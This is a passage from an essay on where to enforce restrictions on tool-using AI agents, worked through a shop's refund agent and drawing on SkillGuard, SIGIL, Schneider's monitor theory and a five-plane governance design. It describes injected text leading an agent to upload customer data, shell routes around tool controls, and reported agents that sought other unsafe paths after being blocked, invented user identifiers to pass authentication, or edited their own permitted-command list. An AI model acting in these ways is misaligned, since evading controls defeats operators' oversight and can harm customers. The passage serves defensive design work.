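In *Harnessing Agent Skills*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 agent systems and 51 academic papers. They recommend keeping a skill's instructions separate from the decision about its permissions. When they applied their design to two existing agent systems, their checks exposed a shell that the rules on file tools did not cover. Restricting a sub-agent's file tools would do little to limit its access to files if it also had such a shell.

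The shop could run its complaints skill in a sub-agent that has no shell and has its own token, which is valid only for refunds on complaints that have been examined. The operator, not the skill's author, should choose these limits. The separate token also lets the refund server record which sub-agent made each payment.

### Which skill caused an action

Finding the responsible skill is much harder when several share one context. Suppose the shop installs one skill that tidies the complaints list by marking anything older than 30 days as examined, and another that refunds every examined complaint. Together they refund complaints nobody has read. Removing either skill would have prevented these refunds, so both caused them, although only one mentions refunds. But if two skills each call for the same refund, removing just one would not prevent it.

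Xia and colleagues propose logging, for every run, which skills the agent had loaded when it acted, each skill's version and the permission decisions. As they point out, such a log can associate a skill with an action but can't establish that the skill caused it, since an agent might load a skill and ignore it.

Asking the agent is unreliable because its explanation may not match what influenced it. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) therefore tests an agent's claim to have used a skill separately from its answer. In *AECG* (2026), two independent model judges compare the text of each skill with the full record of a failed run. The system attributes the failure to a skill only if both judges choose the same one, and the judges are told to abstain if they cannot tell several candidates apart. This avoids some false attributions but leaves some failures unexplained. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory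 Attribution* (2026) includes a case in which a harmful action had no single source, because earlier exchanges had prepared the way for a later instruction.

Controlled comparisons give stronger evidence. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) uses them to trace failures to particular skills, and *Not All Skills Help* (2026) measures a skill's effect by hiding it from the agent on one task at a time. In a test with 103 skills and 15 tasks, nearly every skill helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so a skill's record on earlier tasks is weak evidence of what it did in a new one.

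All of these methods work after the event, but a gateway has to decide whether to allow a refund before it is paid. SkillGuard labels each permission with the skill that supplied it, but checks actions against one list of permissions for the whole session. The label shows which skill's manifest permitted an action, but a different skill may have prompted it. If the refund skill is allowed to read complaints and a reporting skill is allowed to post to websites, the session can do both, and customers' complaints could end up online. An explicit denial in the refund skill's manifest might prevent this, depending on which rule takes priority.

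SIGIL avoids having to identify the cause. If two loaded skills have permissions P₁ and P₂, the agent can by default use only those they share:

P₁ ∩ P₂

Any permission that only one skill declares needs the user's approval, so the reporting skill cannot use the refund skill's access to payments without the user's knowledge. Shen and colleagues report that SIGIL mitigated 90.2% of attacks that relied on interactions between skills. But each additional skill can only shrink the set of shared permissions. If the refund and reporting skills shared only permission to read files, almost every useful action would need approval. SIGIL works when the agent loads a skill, and Shen and colleagues intend it to complement systems such as Progent that check individual calls.

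### Author effort and approval prompts

The most practical objection to manifests is that skill authors won't write good ones. Few skills in the marketplaces list any tools. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills, most of them from one team, and even there 63 list no tools. Of the 100 that do, 94 include a shell, which makes the rest of the list nearly irrelevant unless a sandbox restricts the shell. Xia and colleagues add that someone has to keep the skill's declarations and the company's policy consistent as both change.

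Enforcement would give authors a reason to declare the permissions their skills need, because a skill with a missing permission would stop working. It would also tempt them to declare more than they need, as many phone developers did. A company that uses only a few skills can avoid this by writing the manifests itself. SkillGuard's researchers needed an average of 7.4 entries per skill, and two people working separately mostly chose the same ones. But they were experts who could run the skills first, and the drop in completed tasks on Codex suggests that even their manifests left out some legitimate actions.

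Approval fatigue is the other common objection. SkillGuard's developers rated 53% of the permissions they found in marketplace skills as dangerous, and SkillGuard is designed to ask the user about these even when the manifest declares them. The developers reply that their results are a lower bound, because real users would refuse some of the requests the tests approved. Each refusal would add some protection, but users who approve nearly everything would add little.

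SkillGuard stopped about half of the otherwise successful attacks without any help from users. Most of the remaining attacks used permissions the skills needed, so a prompt would have to give the user enough detail to recognise the misuse. "Allow this skill to call the payment service?" is not enough, but adding the order, the account and the name of the employee who examined the complaint might be. If the shop has those records, though, the refund server can check them itself and ask a person only when something doesn't match.

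## Which layer can hold which restriction

The refund server is a good place to check that an employee has examined a complaint, because it can use the shop's records and handles every call to the refund tool. For most restrictions, the right place is less obvious. Two older results help to find it: an argument from 1984 about where to put a function in a network, and a proof from 2000 about what a monitor can enforce by observing a program.

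### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, asked which functions a network should provide and which it should leave to the programs that use it. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. A faulty disk, a memory error, a bug in the copying program or the network can damage the file. A perfectly reliable network removes only one of these risks, so the copying program still has to check the result. It can read the new copy back from the disk, calculate a checksum (a short value derived from the contents) and compare it with the original's. With this check in place, a more reliable network only reduces the number of retries.

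Programmers at MIT assumed that files would arrive intact because their network checked each packet for errors as it travelled between gateways. But one gateway had a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million while it copied data internally, where no check applied. The fault gradually corrupted the source code of an operating system, and the owners had to correct the files by hand from old listings.

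The end-to-end argument is that a function belongs in the program that has the information to carry it out completely. A partial version elsewhere may improve performance, but it doesn't remove the need for the complete one. If the shop's agent repeats a refund request after a lost acknowledgement, the network carries two separate messages, but the refund server can recognise the repeat from its record of payments. The same reasoning favours checking the customer's account on the refund server.

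Tran and colleagues use the end-to-end argument to support control in the network. They treat the agent as the endpoint and point out that a manipulated agent cannot reliably block its own leaks, because it would be enforcing the rule on itself. There is a precedent in the 1984 paper, where Saltzer and colleagues wanted applications to encrypt their own data but accepted that a network might also encrypt all traffic to stop a misbehaving program from deliberately exposing information. They considered these to be different requirements and thought neither kind of encryption could fully meet both.

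Tran and colleagues are right that the model should not enforce its own limits, but their caveats about oversharing and manipulated context show that the network cannot enforce all of those limits alone.

Saltzer and colleagues called their argument a guideline and warned that it depends on identifying the ends correctly. In a live phone call, for example, a short gap is better than a delay because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat something, but in a recorded message accuracy matters more than delay. The shop's rules also have different ends. For a refund, the end is the server that makes the payment, while for a leak it is the last point where the shop still controls the data.

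### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that observe a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Reference monitors and firewalls are examples. A monitor that instead refuses the step and lets the program continue, as ScopeGate does, can't enforce a wider range of rules.

Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. A rule has to meet three conditions:

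1. It judges each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

If P(r) means that run r obeys the rule, the last two conditions are:

```text
not P(r)  ⇒  not P(r followed by s), for every finite r and every s
not P(r)  ⇒  not P(first i steps of r), for some finite i
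```

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read one. A version for the shop would be:

| What the monitor remembers | Agent reads customer data | Agent uploads a file |
|---|---|---|
| No customer data read | Allow, and remember it | Allow |
| Customer data read | Allow | Refuse |

A monitor of this kind cannot guarantee that every customer with a broken kettle eventually gets a refund. However long a customer has waited, the refund could still arrive, so the monitor can never detect a definite violation.

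A monitor also cannot exactly enforce the rule that an upload must reveal nothing about customers' addresses. An upload reveals something about an address if the agent would have uploaded something different had the address been different, but the monitor observes only one run. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as the one in the table, but it will then block some harmless uploads. FIDES's policies had a similar drawback.

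Even an enforceable rule works only if it identifies the right events. Schneider warned that a program might have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The shop's rule would have to cover the upload tool, email, web requests from the shell, and address lookups like the one that leaked secrets from Claude Code, because the agent could still send data out through any channel the rule missed.

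Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends Schneider's result to agents, whose actions carry data and often cannot be undone. A gate that decides before each action can enforce a safety rule exactly if it can track compliance from the facts it receives. Ray considers an assistant that handles email and payments:

- A daily limit on transfers to each recipient needs only a running total and a trusted clock.
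- A rule to send nothing after the user withdraws access requires remembering one event.
- A rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients requires a judgement about what the email contains, and a model making that judgement will sometimes be wrong.

For the third kind of rule, Ray uses a standard result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For any rate of missed violations an operator accepts, there is a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions that no combination of checks using the same information can beat. A better classifier can approach that minimum, but only more information can lower it. This result applies to a single decision whose circumstances don't depend on the gate. Over a whole task, an agent may respond to a refusal by trying something else, so tests of an agent without a gate may not predict how well the gate will work.

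Some rules also need a component that can delay an action. Ray's example is a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A gate that has to allow or refuse each payment immediately cannot enforce this rule, but a system that holds payments until the confirmation arrives can. The shop's refund server could hold payments in this way.

### Four questions about a control

These results, together with Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, suggest four questions to ask about any proposed control:

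1. Does every relevant action pass through it?
2. Can the agent alter it?
3. Does it have the facts the rule needs?
4. Who maintains it?

A control that covers only the usual route is weak against an agent that looks for others. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, describes agents that found other unsafe paths after a control blocked the direct one, and that invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. The shop's rules for MCP tools are therefore of limited use while its shell can reach the payment company.

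An agent can alter a control if it can write to the control's settings or take over the environment where the control runs. Amp changed its own list of permitted commands, and Istio warns that a compromised service may be able to remove the sidecar in its own pod. A control on another machine, or in a part of the computer that the agent's commands cannot change, is safer from such interference.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* compares six positions for a control, from a guard beside the model to a check in the service that owns the resource. The closer a control is to the resource, the more power it has to enforce a decision, but the less information it has about the task. The service itself often has no information beyond who holds the credential.

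How precisely a rule can be written also depends on the form in which actions arrive. *Tether* (2026) gives two versions of a rule against uploading a file copied from any server on a list, unless the agent has since rewritten the file. When the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, the rule can refer to those actions directly. When the agent has only a general shell, each action arrives as command text, and the rule can only approximate what its author intended.

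A control must also rely on facts that an attacker cannot fake. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined whether monitors could enforce rules about sequences of actions in recorded attacks. Rules that used timing and relationships between actions could make finer distinctions, but they relied on parts of the record that an attacker could write. The shop's refund rule should therefore depend on a field that only employees can change, not on the text of a complaint.

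Rules need maintenance to stay correct. Schneider recommended dividing a policy into simple rules and, where possible, enforcing each in the component where all its relevant events occur, so that the rule depends only on that component. This also suits how companies divide work. The shop's payments team can maintain the refund rules, and its platform team the network rules. If nobody is responsible for the list of approved domains, the file-sharing service may stay on it long after the last supplier has stopped using the service.

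### The five cases compared

In the table below, "protocol" means MCP's own authorisation and annotations. "Runtime" covers checks in the harness, sandboxes and compartments, and "network" covers gateways, meshes and egress filters. Each cell gives the best result that careful configuration can realistically achieve.

| Case | Protocol | Runtime | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified refund | No: scopes don't establish whose account it is | Yes, if a check compares the account with the one on file | Yes, if a gateway reads the arguments and can consult the shop's records |
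| Leak to an approved domain | No: a good upload and a bad one have the same annotation | Partly: labels can restrict the data, or the operator can remove the upload tool | Partly: a proxy that decrypts traffic can require the shop's own account |
| Shell detour | No: the shell doesn't use MCP | Yes, if the shell cannot read the payment key | Yes, if the agent has no other route to the payment company |
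| Over-privileged subtask | Yes, for MCP tools, if the second agent has its own narrower token | Yes, if the second agent starts without refunds or an unrestricted shell | Partly: a mesh can refuse its calls if it runs under its own account |
| Harmful skill | No: the skill uses permitted tools | Only if a check requires proof that an employee examined the complaint | Only with the same proof, though a gateway can cap the number of refunds |

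Both the runtime and the network can make the right decision about the unverified refund, but both need the account on file. The refund server can make the same check without relying on a gateway to relay the records. The server should make the final decision, according to the end-to-end argument, but an earlier check can save it some work or give the agent a more useful error message.

The shop can rely on the server's check only if the agent cannot use the shell to bypass it. Keeping the key where the shell cannot reach it prevents this over every network route. Blocking network access to the payment company adds protection if someone later leaves a key in a folder the shell can read, provided the agent cannot remove the block.

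The protocol does best on the over-privileged subtask because the server only has to identify the calling agent. The operator still has to choose the second agent's scopes and make sure the runtime doesn't also pass on the first agent's token or shell.

The leak is harder to prevent because the relevant facts are in different places. The runtime can record that the agent has read customers' addresses, while a proxy can identify which account will receive the upload. Neither fact alone shows that the upload is improper. The shop can pass labels from the runtime to the proxy, or avoid the problem by giving the agent a download-only tool.

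For the harmful skill, employees may examine complaints without recording that they have done so, in which case no layer can check whether they did. A gateway can still cap the number of refunds. Ray's analysis shows that a gate can enforce such caps exactly, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* found that none of the ten types of mechanism it reviewed did more than partly limit an agent's cumulative actions in proportion to its task. Deciding how many refunds a particular backlog should require is much harder than counting them.

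### A permitted action with a bad purpose

Suppose an employee asks the agent to send a file of customer complaints to a contractor who analyses them for the shop. A month later the employee makes the same request, but this time the contractor has privately offered to buy the customers' addresses. The agent sends the same kind of file to the same account, using the same permissions.

A monitor that receives the same facts for both requests must either allow both, including the theft, or block both, including the legitimate analysis. DelegateGuard proves a similar limit for monitors that ignore the content of a message, but here even the content doesn't help. Asking for a declared purpose adds little, because a dishonest employee can give the usual one.

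More information can help if the different purpose leaves a trace, such as a shop record that the contractor's work ended last week. Otherwise, moving the control to another layer won't solve the problem. The shop can still reduce the damage by removing addresses from the file, limiting its size or requiring a second employee to approve the transfer, although that employee may have no reason to object.

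Harm can also come from a series of actions that are each acceptable. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, most existing systems check the safety of single actions, but none reliably connects this to the safety of a whole task at scale. A company can address part of this gap by making one component responsible for the whole sequence.

### One authority for all the layers

In June 2026 Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposed a design of this kind. A "plane" here is a group of controls with one function. The reasoning plane, which is a policy engine and not the agent's model, makes every decision. It considers the agent's plan, what the agent has already done in the session, and the chain of people and agents that delegated the task. Four other planes carry out its decisions:

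- The network plane controls which services the agent can contact.
- The identity plane issues short-lived credentials.
- The endpoint plane checks the environment in which the agent runs.
- The data plane limits which records the agent can retrieve.

The reasoning plane has more responses than allowing or refusing an action. It can pause the agent, ask a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify a request, wait for a condition, or roll back earlier actions. In the shop, the design might handle the leak as follows:

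1. The agent asks to read customers' addresses. The reasoning plane allows this, but removes permission for outside uploads for the rest of the session.
2. The identity plane issues credentials without that permission, and the data plane returns only the records the task needs.
3. Injected text leads the agent to request an upload to the file-sharing service. The reasoning plane refuses because the agent no longer has permission.
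4. The system combines the decision and each plane's report in a single record.

If a plane must act before the request proceeds and cannot carry out its instruction, the request fails. Rolling back an action is less dependable, because nobody can unsend an email and a payment may be impossible to recover. Tallam therefore requires explicit authorisation for actions that cannot be undone.

The main argument for this design is that independent layers may each approve part of a harmful sequence. Suppose one monitor handles only file reads, another handles only uploads, and they don't communicate. The first lets the agent read addresses, which is proper if the agent doesn't upload them, and the second lets it upload a report, which is proper if it hasn't read any addresses. The monitors can't prevent the combination without also blocking one of these actions when it is legitimate, so some component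 needs information about both events.

A single authority can also apply one rule to several ways of causing the same effect. If refunds above $100 need a manager's approval, an agent might issue several smaller credits instead. Tallam ties approval to the power to give customers money, whichever tool the agent uses. If refunds and credits had separate controls, the teams responsible for them would have to keep their rules consistent. They might also keep separate logs, which would make the full sequence of actions harder to reconstruct.

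The evidence for the design is limited. Tallam built the policy engine and tested it with simulated versions of the agent and the four enforcement planes. In 5,000 random delegation chains, the engine always calculated the correct permissions, and it rejected all 5,000 attempts to expand them. Decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average. The tests didn't measure how many attacks the whole system would stop or how much useful work it would block.

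The design also depends on agent software that lets the reasoning plane intervene at seven points, from forming a plan to recording the result. Tallam says every agent runtime allows this just before a tool call, but few let outside software inspect the plan when the agent forms it. A company using an ordinary runtime would therefore lose much of the benefit. The company would also need a policy language that can express all these decisions, and Tallam leaves its design to future work.

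### Consistency against a single point of failure

An attacker who controlled the reasoning plane would control every decision, which Tallam calls "catastrophic". Tamper-evident records could help investigators discover the attack later, but they would not prevent the payments. Ordinary mistakes would spread in the same way, because four planes would carry out a wrong decision without testing whether it was right. An outage could also stop every agent in the company, because the system refuses actions it cannot check.

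Schneider showed that monitors used together enforce all of their separate rules, because any one of them can stop an action. If an attacker disables the gateway, the refund server can still reject a stranger's account and the sandbox can still hide the payment key. This protection depends on the monitors failing independently, since two checks that read the same corrupted customer record will make the same mistake.

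Tallam would run the reasoning plane next to the agent, either in the same process or in a sidecar, to avoid the delay of contacting another machine at each of the seven points. But this makes it easier for a compromised runtime to interfere with the reasoning plane. Agent actions usually take from 100 milliseconds to several seconds, so the shop could probably tolerate the delay of sending at least its refund decisions to a separate machine.

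The shop can get much of the consistency without giving one component complete control. Each layer would keep a few fixed rules that the central authority cannot override, such as the refund server's check on accounts. The authority would add rules that depend on events in several layers, but only to restrict actions further. Tallam's failure rule is compatible with this, because an action stops if an instruction conflicts with a plane's own constraints. An attacker who took over the authority could halt the shop's refunds or lift the added restrictions, but could not make the refund server pay an account that its own rules reject.
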